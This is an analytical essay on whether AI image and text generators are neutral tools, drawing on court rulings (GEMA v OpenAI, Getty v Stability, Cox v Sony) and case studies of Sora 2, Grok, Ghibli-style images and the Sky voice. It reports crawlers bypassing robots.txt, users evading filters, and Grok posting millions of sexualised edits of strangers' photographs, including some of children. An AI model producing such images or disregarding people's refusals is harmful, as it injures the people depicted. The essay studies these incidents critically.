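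*State of the AI Bots* (2025), a report by TollBit, a company that monitors bots and licenses content, found that 13.3% of AI bot visits bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reports that TollBit's figure for the fourth quarter was 30%. PPC Land gives a TollBit figure of about 15% for European sites in the first half of 2026, but this is the share of page-fetching programs that reached forbidden pages, not the share of visits, so it does not show that behaviour improved. TollBit counts every request for a forbidden page, even if the bot's operator has said publicly that the rule does not apply to the bot. The company also has a commercial interest in the problem, so its figures are better evidence that disobedience is common than of its exact rate.

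Hutiri and colleagues cite research in which bots complied less as the file's instructions became stricter, and many bots seldom checked the file at all. If that is generally true, the owners who refuse most completely are the least likely to have their refusal followed.

A developer can also obtain data from sites that block its crawler, even if it obeys every instruction it receives. Cui and colleagues found 1,583 sites that completely blocked OpenAI's training crawler but gave Common Crawl full access. A developer could get those pages from Common Crawl's archive without visiting the sites.

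The same researchers looked for refused text inside finished models. They gave each model a sentence from a site that blocked AI crawlers and asked for the next one. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro closely matched 112 of 1,796 sentences. This is weak evidence that crawlers disobeyed, because the prompt included words from the sentence the model was supposed to remember, so the model may have pieced some of the answers together. The sentences also dated from before May 2023. OpenAI, whose model the researchers also tested, did not announce its training crawler's name until that August, so site owners could not have refused it by name when they published the text. Developers may therefore have collected some of the matching pages before the owners refused. Cui and colleagues add that licensing deals and data resellers could explain other matches.

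Site owners who do not trust crawlers to follow robots.txt can have them blocked. Cloudflare (2025) offered to write its customers' robots.txt files and to block AI bots on pages that carry advertisements. PPC Land reports that this kind of blocking became the default for new domains on 15 September 2026 and covers both training crawlers and programs that act for a user. Blocking is harder to ignore than a text file, but it has limits. TollBit notes that some AI browsers look like human visitors in a site's logs. Google also uses the same crawler for search and AI training, so an owner who blocks it may disappear from search results. To refuse only the training, the owner has to use robots.txt and rely on Google to respect it.

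### Does opt-out amount to opt-in by default?

Hutiri and colleagues say that "opt-out means opt-in by default", meaning that companies with an opt-out rule treat people who have said nothing as if they had opted in.

This is true of how the system behaves, since a generator with an opt-out rule will draw a silent person just as readily as one who has given permission. But it follows from the definition of an opt-out rule, so no evidence could count against it. It also does not mean that silent people have consented, and Hutiri and colleagues do not believe that they have.

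They also argue that even an artist who refuses may end up in the same position as one who agreed. Copies of her work can exist all over the internet, new AI systems keep appearing, and an opt-out that arrives after training does not remove what the model has learned. No artist can keep track of every copy and every new system, and companies may ignore the opt-outs she does file.

Refused pages do reach training collections through third parties, and many page fetchers never check for a refusal. But in Liu and colleagues' test, most of the large companies' training crawlers stayed away when the file told them to, so refusing still has some effect. An artist who keeps her work on one site and blocks those crawlers from the start is probably better off than one who does nothing, though she cannot be sure that nobody will take her work.

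Shoptet may be a more direct counterexample. European law uses an opt-out rule, yet most Shoptet shops send a refusal even though few of their owners are likely to have changed the setting. Lawenda notes that the law has not settled whether a host's default counts as the rightholder's own decision. If it does, an opt-out rule treats silent people as willing only when nobody refuses on their behalf. A host can refuse for thousands of sites at once, and a different host could just as easily give permission for all of them.

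Nobody can do the same for the actor's face. Her agent could send opt-out forms to the companies the agent knows about, but no host controls all the newspapers, fan pages and social media accounts that publish her photograph. The claim is therefore much closer to the truth for likenesses than for websites. If one newspaper lets crawlers in, a model can learn her face from its archive, and whether users get her portrait will depend on the company's rule for such requests.

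## How do defenders of the instrumental view reply?

A company whose generator draws the actor after she has refused can answer that a user asked for the portrait and the company only supplied the means. Some researchers think about their own field in a similar way. For *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, van Miltenburg (2025) asked researchers who work on text-generating systems about the harms their work might cause. One called the question ridiculous, because the harms of "a hammer, a kitchen sink, or any implement" depend on how creative one wants to get. Another said people could misuse the technology "like any other". Other respondents named specific harms, such as impersonation and scams. Only 23 people answered, from a mailing list of more than 400, so the survey doesn't show how common the view is among researchers.

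OpenAI has defended a more developed version of this view in court. GEMA, a German society that manages songwriters' rights, sued two OpenAI companies because ChatGPT had reproduced lyrics from nine well-known German songs. According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), OpenAI argued that users direct the creative process with their prompts and use the software as an aid, so the user alone makes any copy. It also wanted the court to adjust the liability rules for general-purpose AI, as courts have done for search engines and platforms. OpenAI made these arguments to win a case, so they may not be anyone's considered philosophy, but they are a clear statement of the instrumental view.

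### The user chooses the output

ChatGPT produces nothing until somebody types a request. OpenAI told the Munich court that the prompt largely determines the output, and that the operator cannot predict exactly what the system will generate. If a fan has read the actor's interviews and asks for her portrait anyway, he has decided to override her refusal, and he can't shift the blame to the software.

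The fan is responsible, but it doesn't follow that nobody else is. A bank robber and a getaway driver can both be fully responsible for the same robbery. Users also vary in how much they choose. The fan picks out the actor by typing her name, but the model supplies her face, which he might be unable to describe. Someone who asks for "a film star at a premiere" and gets a recognisable picture of her hasn't chosen her. At the other extreme, a user may spend an hour describing her features one by one until his prompt gets past the filter.

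The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) made a similar distinction. GEMA's lawyers had asked simple questions, such as what the words of a particular song were, which is much like asking for a portrait of someone by name. The court held that OpenAI controlled the copying because it had trained its models on the lyrics and was responsible for the models' design, and that a user did not become the copier merely by entering a prompt. It added that control might pass to a user who provokes an output. OpenAI said GEMA's lawyers had done this by testing prompts repeatedly and setting up custom versions of ChatGPT as experts on song lyrics, but the court still considered the prompts simple.

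In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court in London also held a developer responsible for its system's output. Getty, a photo agency, had sued the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which sometimes put imitations of the agency's watermarks on its pictures. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the judge held Stability, rather than the person who typed the prompt, responsible for the resulting trade mark infringement because the company had ultimate control over the training data. This seems fair, since someone who wants a picture for a blog has no reason to ask for a watermark.

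The philosopher David Morrow argues against neutrality on the grounds that technology can influence people's choices even when they know what they are choosing. John Danaher discusses the argument in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Morrow assumes that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of their options. One of his examples is a woman who likes musicals and lives three hours from New York. Seeing a Broadway show would take nine hours, including travel, so she goes to her local theatre instead. If a high-speed train cut this to five hours, she might start going to Broadway, even though her taste in musicals hadn't changed.

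Morrow argues against the claim that an invention can have bad consequences only if people have vicious preferences or act out of ignorance. He gives counterexamples in which people with ordinary preferences cause harm together. For instance, overfishing with a rod is hard, but industrial equipment makes it easy for every fisherman to take too much, and the fish population may collapse.

Portraits can work in the same way. To use invented numbers, suppose 100,000 people would mildly enjoy having a picture of the actor. Perhaps 50 would bother if they had to paint it or pay an illustrator, but perhaps 20,000 would if it took ten seconds. None of these fans needs to be vicious, and one more portrait makes little difference, but 20,000 portraits could crowd real photographs out of a search for her name.

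A defender of neutrality can object that the users are to blame. Morrow replies that a preference is vicious only if it deserves condemnation in itself, and that we can't assume that everyone is a saint when we create or criticise technologies. Danaher is less sure, because a fisherman who knows he is contributing to overfishing deserves some blame. Fans who know about the actor's refusal deserve some too, but most won't know unless somebody tells them, and the company could tell them whenever they type her name. Danaher also worries that Morrow's exception for ignorance makes neutrality too easy to establish. That worry is especially serious here, because the generator's design affects whether its users stay ignorant.

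Pitt could accept all this, since he denies that artefacts contain values but doesn't deny that they have effects. But Morrow shows why a tool can make a difference even when the user chose what to do. People who don't use AI, such as the actor, may also be affected by those who do. Van Miltenburg makes the general point in reply to a respondent who remarked that nobody has to use AI.

### A general-purpose tool, like a camera

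People can use a camera to photograph a willing sitter or to spy through a bedroom window, and nobody expects the manufacturer to approve each picture. Image generators also have many harmless uses. A defender of the instrumental view can therefore argue that makers deserve criticism only if they build a tool specifically for wrongdoing or encourage customers to misuse it.

American copyright law comes close to this position. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered the Betamax, a home video recorder that many buyers used to copy films and programmes. A lower court had held Sony, the manufacturer, liable. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. People could lawfully record a programme to watch later, so the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", and selling it to the public did not make Sony liable for buyers' illegal copies.

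The US Supreme Court restated and narrowed the grounds for liability in March 2026, in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al.* Cox provides internet connections to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, record companies' agents sent it 163,148 notices about connections that people had used to share music illegally, and a jury later awarded the companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment against Cox. It held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe, and that copyright owners can prove this only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. A provider is not liable merely because it knows that some customers will infringe and does too little to stop them, though the users who share the songs remain liable.

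By analogy, this rule would clear the company in Case A, which offers a general image model with no way to refuse. It might even clear the seller in Case C, whose app turns photographs into sexual images, if enough couples used it by agreement. But an advertisement inviting customers to undress their classmates would count against the seller, much as it did under van de Poel's test.

Unlike a camera or a Betamax, a generator supplies an actor's face itself, because its developer trained it on pictures of her. A photographer needs the actor in front of the lens, and a Betamax could record a film only if a broadcaster transmitted it. LG München I relied on a similar difference. German courts treat someone who uses an online radio recorder as the maker of the copy, but the judges held that OpenAI's models are not recording devices, since OpenAI is responsible for what they contain. For the same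 reason, the judges refused to treat OpenAI like the operator of a hosting platform or an online marketplace.

The company that runs a hosted generator also knows more about each use than Cox did. Cox could connect a notice to an account, but not to a particular person in a household or coffee shop. An image service receives the whole request. If the actor's refusal is on file and her name is in the prompt, the company has enough information to notice the conflict before generating the picture.

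Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule too narrow, and she explained why specific knowledge matters. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, can count as intending to help with the shooting even without wanting it to happen. The same does not follow for gun manufacturers who know only that some dealers make illegal sales. An image service with the actor's refusal on file has specific knowledge like that of the person handing over the gun, though it risks far less serious harm.

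Image generators have many different good uses, which is still a strong reason not to ban them or blame a developer for every picture somebody makes. It is a much weaker reason for leaving out a refusal check. A defender would have to show that the check would ruin many of those uses, but blocking portraits of one actor leaves nearly every other picture available.

### What the court rulings leave open

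The American rulings put responsibility on users while the Munich and London rulings put it largely on companies, but the courts were answering different questions. *Sony* and *Cox* concerned when a company is liable for someone else's copying. The Munich court decided that OpenAI had done the copying itself. If an American court reached the same conclusion about a company that runs a generator, the rule in *Cox* would not protect that company.

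The outcome in London also depended on matters unrelated to the ethics of image generation. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom. New Law Journal's *AI copyright clash* reports that Getty's remaining copyright claim failed because the model's weights did not reproduce the photographs. The trade mark claim succeeded only for what CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) describes as "specific and quite limited instances" of watermarks from early versions of the model.

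Both European cases have gone to appeal. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the German case as pending at a higher court in Munich. In London, the judge let Getty appeal on copyright because no court had previously considered whether an AI model could be an "infringing copy" (High Court of Justice, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*). She did not let Stability appeal against the trade mark finding, Mondaq reports. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's case in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026). The EU's top court is considering a similar question. In a non-binding opinion, one of its advisers said Google may be liable for copyright infringement in what its Gemini chatbot writes, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google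 Opinion*.

Final judgments would not settle the philosophical dispute either. Pitt could welcome the Munich ruling, since it holds a company responsible without attributing any value to the software. Someone could also accept *Cox* as good law and still think the company behaved badly. The record companies pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement reported to it. The US Supreme Court did not need to decide whether Cox had behaved decently. It was reluctant to expand a form of liability that Congress had not expressly created.

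The actor's complaint also falls largely outside these cases. She usually doesn't own the copyright in photographs of herself, and her face is not a trade mark. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the Munich court considered the songwriters' personality rights only because ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to them, and that it dismissed that claim. The rulings are more useful as evidence about responsibility in general, because two courts considered whether the user or the company was responsible for particular outputs, and both held the company responsible.

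### Leaving something out is not deciding it

The company in Case A didn't build a refusal list, but it never announced that it would ignore refusals. Every product lacks countless features, and it would be absurd to say that its makers decided against each one. Most people also think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it.

An omission that nobody noticed is not a decision, but failing to prevent harm is easiest to excuse in a bystander. Someone who digs a well and leaves it uncovered is more to blame if someone falls in than a stranger who walked past it. The company in Case A is more like the person who dug the well, because it trained the model that draws the actor.

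A company's excuse that it decided nothing also gets weaker as it learns more. On the argument from defaults, keeping a rule after a complaint is a choice, even if nobody chose the rule originally. LG München I found that OpenAI had known since at least 2021 that its models memorised training data. In the London case, Stability blocked the prompts that Getty said had produced infringing pictures, and Getty dropped its claim about those pictures because the block had achieved most of what Getty wanted. A company that can do this for a large agency with good lawyers needs a reason for not doing it for one actor. It may have one, since handling a million individual requests is harder than handling a single lawsuit, but then it is defending a decision on grounds of difficulty and can no longer say that it made none.

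Cost and feasibility can be good excuses. OpenAI told the Munich court that it took many measures against outputs resembling the training data but could not rule them out completely. It also said that no known method could make a trained model forget a particular text. Nobody can reasonably demand the impossible, but a partial measure may still be possible, and a developer who knows that it cannot undo training has more reason to consider people's refusals before training starts.

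Defenders can also say that even a blameworthy omission is a fault in the company, not in the program. Critics have a weaker reply to this. They can't use Miller's principle to judge missing features, and van de Poel would say only that the program fails to embody a good value. They can use Klenk's test to condemn the program itself, but only if there is reason to oppose what the program makes easy.

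### The guardrails belong to the operator

Suppose two companies run the same open-weights model. One blocks requests to depict anyone on its refusal list, and the other allows requests to depict anyone. The two services treat an actor on that list differently only because the companies have different policies. A defender of the instrumental view may conclude that the model itself is neutral and that the guardrails reflect only the operator's values.

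The first half of this is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If two schools set the same unfair exam and one marks it more leniently, the difference lies in the marking, but the exam is still unfair. Similarly, two copies of a model could just as easily share a value as both lack one.

Developers also make many choices before an operator adds any filter. The High Court of Justice explains that the weights of a model such as Stable Diffusion are random numbers before training. A model in that state could not draw the actor. It learned to draw her because engineers chose the training objective and somebody included pictures of her in the training data.

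Some of a language model's restraint is in its weights too. OpenAI told the Munich court that it repeatedly adjusts its models' weights after the main training, partly to stop the models from producing unwanted content. According to the judgment, people also compare sample answers and rate them for qualities such as clarity, relevance and politeness, and developers use these ratings to teach a model human preferences. OpenAI accused GEMA's lawyers of pushing its model off its "neutral path". But OpenAI's own judgements about good and bad answers had helped to create whatever normal path the model had.

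The Munich and London cases differ on whether a model can contain copies of the works used in training. LG München I found the lyrics fixed in the parameters of OpenAI's models, even though nobody could point to a separate block of data for each song. In the London case, Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion stored no copies of its photographs. This difference matters for copyright but less for neutrality, because a library can keep millions of copies without wronging anyone, and a model could produce the actor's face without storing a photograph of her.

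The distinction between a model and its guardrails is most useful once a developer has published the weights. A man who downloads a model, deletes the filter and makes pictures of his former girlfriend is responsible for deleting the filter as well as making the pictures. The developer is responsible for publishing a model that could make such pictures, despite knowing how easily people could remove the filter.

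### People imitate one another too

Impressionists copy actors' voices, caricaturists draw politicians who dislike the results, and painters learn by copying other painters. A defender may ask why these practices, if they are permissible, should become wrong when someone uses software. OpenAI made a related argument in Munich, comparing a model's analysis of its training data to a person's enjoyment of a work, which copyright law doesn't restrict.

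Condemning a picture merely because a computer made it would be arbitrary. But people can also wrong each other by imitation, as Tom Waits's successful lawsuit over an advertisement shows. The comparison with human imitators can therefore show only that a particular machine imitation is no worse than a permissible human one, not that machine imitation is acceptable in general.

The comparison between training and reading also has limits. Reading a song doesn't ordinarily create a product that can reproduce it for anyone who asks. German copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. LG München I held that this exception covers copies made while compiling training data, but not the memorised copies in the finished model. In a later judgment, LG München I (2026) ordered another defendant not to copy several songs to train a music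 generator without permission.

OpenAI also relied on exceptions for quotation and pastiche, a form of artistic imitation. The court replied that a model cannot engage intellectually with a work it quotes, and has no personality to express through pastiche. A user, however, can do both. The judges noted that the simple prompts in the case had no artistic content, so someone who used a generator to make a pointed parody might have a better defence.

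Scale matters more than the machine's lack of a personality. An impressionist needs practice and can appear on only one stage at a time. An illustrator asked to draw the actor may know about her refusal and decline. Another may accept, but if 1,000 fans want pictures, people have 1,000 chances to consider whether to make one. A generator without a refusal check removes those chances. Nobody designed the effort of drawing to protect actors, but it did protect them to some extent, so a developer that removes it has a reason to consider what should replace it.

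Working faster does not turn permissible imitation into a violation of someone's rights. If beginners may imitate a painter's style, a machine's ability to do the same in seconds doesn't give her control over that style, even if she loses income.

### If every design embodies values, the claim is trivial

Critics of neutrality sometimes say, as *AI Narrative Breakdown* does, that no AI system is neutral. If every product embodies values because people made choices about it, then a thermos flask does too, and it is no criticism of an image generator to say that it embodies values. Pitt made the same point about value-laden decisions. Van Miltenburg's respondent who mentioned a kitchen sink seems to have had a similar worry about harm, that anyone with enough imagination can think of a harmful use for anything.

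This objection to the slogan is right, but a trivial general claim can have informative instances. Saying that every room has some temperature is trivial, but it is useful to know that a hospital ward is at 12 degrees. Similarly, a critic can say that a particular generator draws living people whose refusals its operator has on file, although the operator could easily block their names. Unlike the slogan, this claim does not apply to thermos flasks. It could be false, other people can check it, and the company can learn from it what to change.

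Calling a technology value-laden is also not necessarily an accusation. Danaher points out in his essay for the IEET that if technology can bias people towards bad outcomes, it can also bias them towards good ones, for example by making medicines cheaper. The refusal list in Case B is also value-laden on most of the tests. The useful comparison is between designs a company could have chosen, such as the same generator with and without the list.

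A defender can still reply that critics can make this specific criticism without mentioning embodied values. It is about pictures, refusals and what the operator could have done, and Pitt can accept all of those. Granting this is a real concession to the instrumental view, because a critic who only wants the company to change its product doesn't need the idea of embodiment. The idea is more useful when there is nobody left to criticise. If the developer of an open-weights model goes bankrupt and its engineers leave, the model will still make it easy to override the actor's refusal, and people deciding whether to host it will still want a way to describe what is wrong with it.

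### Whose values, and whose speech?

A company that builds refusal into its generator has to decide who may refuse, what counts as a refusal and which jokes to exempt. If most people use generators from a few companies, those companies will decide whom millions of people can depict. Politicians could use refusal to suppress pictures that mock them. This objection is more serious than the others because it concerns people who would lose something under a refusal rule and doesn't merely excuse the company.

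Critics can correctly answer, using the argument from defaults, that a generator with no refusal rule also favours somebody, but that doesn't make the refusal rule better. Most of us are glad that a postal service delivers letters without reading them, even though this favours senders over people who would rather not hear from them.

A better answer is that a refusal rule need not impose the company's own taste. A company that blocks whatever it finds vulgar replaces the user's judgement with its own, but if it blocks portraits of the actor because she has refused, the decision about her likeness is hers, and an actor who enjoys such portraits can decide differently. Exceptions to the rule still bring in the company's values, because someone has to decide whether a picture of a minister as a puppet is satire, and a program that matches names against a list cannot do that.

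A company's rule also differs from a law in its reach. If one generator refuses to draw the minister, a cartoonist can still use a pencil or another generator, but a law can reach everyone who publishes such pictures, however they made them. One proposed law is the NO FAKES Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2024 and again in April 2025. The 2025 version would give people a federal right to decide whether others may use their voice or visual likeness in a "digital replica", meaning a highly realistic, computer-generated imitation. People who published unauthorised replicas could be liable, and so could companies offering products primarily designed to make them. The rule for companies resembles the test in *Sony v. Universal*, so a general-purpose image generator would probably escape liability.

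The bill has exceptions for news, commentary, satire and parody, among other uses. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that these do little to help people who can't afford to defend themselves in court. It also expects platforms to rely on filters that remove lawful material. Under the bill, a platform that receives a complaint can protect itself by removing the replica and keeping further copies off its service.

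A written exception may not be enough, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a platform expects to pay $10,000 if it wrongly leaves up an unlawful replica, but to lose only $50 in goodwill if it wrongly removes a lawful joke. If a moderator is 99% sure that a video of the minister is satire, leaving it up has an expected cost of $100 (1% of $10,000), while removing it has an expected cost of $49.50 (99% of $50). The platform therefore expects to save money by removing a video that is almost certainly lawful.

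The opposite problem arises if companies face no liability. Sotomayor warned that, after *Cox*, internet providers could sell connections to every known infringer without doing anything to prevent infringement. To uphold refusal and protect satire, the law would therefore have to make companies liable for removing lawful jokes as well as for ignoring valid complaints. It could, for example, let people whose jokes were removed appeal and recover their losses.

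Limiting refusal to realistic likenesses would also help, and a company could do that without waiting for Congress. Its generator might refuse to make a lifelike video of the minister but still draw a recognisable cartoon of him. Users could then mock him but not make anything like Jordan Peele's Obama video, which worked as a warning only because the fake looked real.

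## What happened when companies changed their rules on likeness and style?

Pitt and his critics can agree that tools have effects. It is less clear how much a company's rule changes what people end up making, since a user who can't get a portrait from one generator may get it from another. Four episodes between 2023 and 2026 provide some evidence. In a natural experiment, an event happens to change one thing and leaves the rest alone. These episodes are rough natural experiments at best, because companies usually change their rules during a public row, when users, journalists and lawyers are changing their behaviour too.

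### Sora 2: people, characters and the dead

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes short videos, and an app for sharing them. Living people could upload a recording of themselves, called a cameo, and decide who else could use it. The app would not depict recognisable public figures without their consent, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*. This opt-in rule did not extend to fictional characters, whose owners had to opt out, as Barkin (2025) explains in *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate*.

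Field (2025) describes in *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama* how users had, within days, made videos of SpongeBob as a Nazi and Pikachu as a criminal. Cartoon Brew reported that talent agencies and studios told their clients to opt out. On 3 October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in *Sora update #1* that owners would get controls over their characters "similar to the opt-in model for likeness". He warned that some videos would still get through.

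Both rules had applied in one app, to the same users and the same model, so comparing them is more informative than comparing the app before and after 3 October. The opt-in rule, rather than a preference for cartoons over celebrities, probably explains why users made fewer videos of famous people who hadn't joined. There was clearly an appetite for videos of famous people. Jake Paul, a boxer and influencer, let everyone use his cameo, and *Forgiveness Before Permission* reports that videos of him drew over a billion views in six days. Paul is not a typical celebrity, though, because he was also an investor in OpenAI and had a large following to promote the videos.

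The rule did not always work. Users made videos with the face and voice of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in. In October 2025, OpenAI expressed regret in a joint statement with Cranston and the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and said it had strengthened its guardrails. After Cranston complained, the company changed how it enforced the rule but not the written rule itself.

Dead people had less protection than living ones because users could at first depict historical figures without asking anyone. When OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request, it said representatives of other public figures could ask for the same. The dead were therefore under an opt-out rule that required someone else to opt out for them.

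Within days of Altman's announcement, users were complaining that the app refused prompts for familiar characters. Their complaints suggest that outputs changed, but don't show by how much. The model had probably changed little. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* suggests that blocking chosen characters may have been easier than removing them from the training data. If OpenAI only blocked them, the same weights could still have drawn Pikachu. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the Sora app, so the later rules were tested only briefly.

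### Grok: editing strangers' photographs

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. In December 2025 it let Grok's public account on X edit pictures. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph, tag Grok and ask for different clothes, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. A single reply now combined the four steps previously needed to make a sexual fake, which *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) lists as finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere else.

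Few of the people in the photographs can have refused beforehand, because few knew strangers could do this to them. Refusals came afterwards. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that one woman wrote on 5 January, about a sexualised picture of herself, "I didn't give you my permission."

On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many. Users could edit photographs before Musk's post, so publicity is the most likely explanation for the surge. This supports part of the instrumental view, since the number of pictures depended heavily on what users chose to do.

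Estimates of how many of the images were sexual differ, mainly because researchers counted different things. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, randomly sampled the images. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) examined a slightly earlier set for the research group AI Forensics. Fontana and colleagues collected their data after X introduced restrictions.

| Source | Images posted | What the researchers counted | Result |
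|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, in 20,000 images | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear, in a sample of 20,000 | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women, estimated from 525,000 images | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied, out of 50,041 with a Grok image | About 3% |

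CCDH calculated its total by classifying 12,995 of its 20,000 sampled images as sexualised and applying that share to the 4.6 million images Grok had made, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample also included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales to about 23,000. With only 101 such images in the sample, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

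The three earlier estimates are based on what the pictures showed, which does not reveal whether the people in them agreed. Musk's own bikini picture, for example, would count as sexualised under CCDH's definition. Fontana and colleagues looked for signs of consent in how users worded their requests. In 57 of their 1,526 confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person depicted, and excluding these cases lowers the rate from 3.05% to 2.94%.

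X at first blamed users. In early January its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes part of the warning. But the company soon changed the tool as well. On 8 January it restricted image-making through the Grok account to paying users, which it later said was partly to hold abusers accountable. On 14 January, DW reported, it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

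The number of images fell considerably after 8 January, but this is poor evidence about rules on likeness because the paywall reduced the number of people who could use the tool, regardless of whom they wanted to depict. The change on 14 January is more relevant. Conger and colleagues found that Grok afterwards largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits. If users had merely lost interest or begun to fear the law, requests for leotards should have failed about as often as requests for bikinis.

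The new block also applied only to the account. Grok's own app and website still let people make sexual images in private. The account and the app faced much the same press coverage and threat of legal action, so neither pressure can easily explain why only the account stopped complying. The comparison is imperfect because people may ask for different things when nobody is watching, but it is the best evidence in this episode that the company's design choices affected what Grok produced.

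The 65% and 3% in the table are not comparable, because CCDH counted any revealing image, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok had fulfilled. Fontana and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the problem grew or shrank. People do seem to have made fewer images of every kind through the account. Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok in late December asked for an image. In the later study, Grok produced an image in about 2.5% of conversations (51,477 of 2,039,067). Some of this gap must come from requests that Grok refused or ignored, which count only in the first figure.

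In the later data, the confirmed cases came from 839 people, and the nine most active were responsible for a fifth of the cases. Banning those nine would have helped a good deal. But 669 of the 839 appeared only once, and a company can't identify someone as an abuser before the first offence. To prevent those cases, the company would have had to change how Grok responded to such requests.

In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still available after the restrictions. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January and kept it open after X announced its new measures. But according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for generating illegal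 images because the law did not cover it.

The European Commission was still investigating X in December 2026, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than enforcement of its existing ones. X already had to assess the risks of its service every year, and none of its three reports had considered Grok. She concludes that the company removed guardrails or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value. The image counts cannot establish these motives, but they do undermine any suggestion that the company could do nothing, because it introduced a block within two weeks of the surge.

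### Living artists and studio styles

OpenAI's image generators had a rule protecting living artists' styles before they had an opt-out for faces, and artists did not have to ask for this protection. DALL·E 3 was meant to decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, and OpenAI described a similar refusal in the system card for the image generator it released in ChatGPT in March 2025.

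Within days of that release, users were turning family photographs into scenes that looked like the films of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company that Hayao Miyazaki co-founded. OpenAI said it blocked the styles of individual living artists but allowed "broader studio styles". Miyazaki was alive, and many people think of the Ghibli style as his. The rule protected a painter who worked under her own name but did not protect Miyazaki, because people knew his style by the name of his company.

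Miyazaki had not clearly refused to let others use AI to imitate him. In 2016, after watching a demonstration of a crawling creature animated with AI, he called it an insult to life itself and said he would never want such technology in his work. That was a refusal to use AI himself, and applying it to other people's imitations takes some interpretation. Even if he had refused, his claim to control the style would be fairly weak, because many animators helped create it.

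The company's rule on style hardly changed, so the Ghibli pictures don't show what happens when a company changes such a rule. The generator had become much better, and shared pictures gave other people the idea of making their own. A fair test would use the same photographs to compare requests that named the studio with requests that named a living illustrator. If only the requests naming the studio succeeded, the rule would explain the difference.

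OpenAI blocked images of all public figures until March 2025, when it began allowing images of adults who had not opted out. As a result, users could make pictures that DALL·E would have refused. But OpenAI introduced a new model at the same time, so nobody can separate the effect of the rule from the effect of a generator that drew faces better. The company's 2026 generator still checks requests against company policy, so the protection for people who object depends on how OpenAI words that policy.

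### The voice called Sky

In the earliest of the four episodes, no user had asked for the voice of Scarlett Johansson, who played an AI companion in the 2013 film *Her*. Johansson said in a public statement that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, invited her in September 2023 to become a voice of ChatGPT, and that she declined. The same month, OpenAI introduced several voices, including one called Sky. When the company demonstrated a more conversational version of ChatGPT in May 2024, Altman posted the single word "her", and many listeners thought Sky sounded like Johansson. She said he had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. OpenAI withdrew the voice after her lawyers wrote to the company.

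OpenAI said that Sky's voice was not an imitation of Johansson's. It said it had recorded another professional actress speaking in her natural voice, and had chosen her before approaching Johansson. The Washington Post later reported that documents and recordings supported this account.

If OpenAI picked the actress because she sounded like Johansson, the case would resemble the advertisement that imitated Tom Waits, and the actress's own consent would not matter. If the resemblance was accidental, Johansson's refusal to lend her own voice gave her no right to silence someone who sounded similar. The other actress had agreed to the use of her voice, and OpenAI removed it because Johansson complained. Altman's post and his second approach to Johansson are reasons to suspect that the company at least welcomed the resemblance, but they don't show that it cast the role with her in mind.

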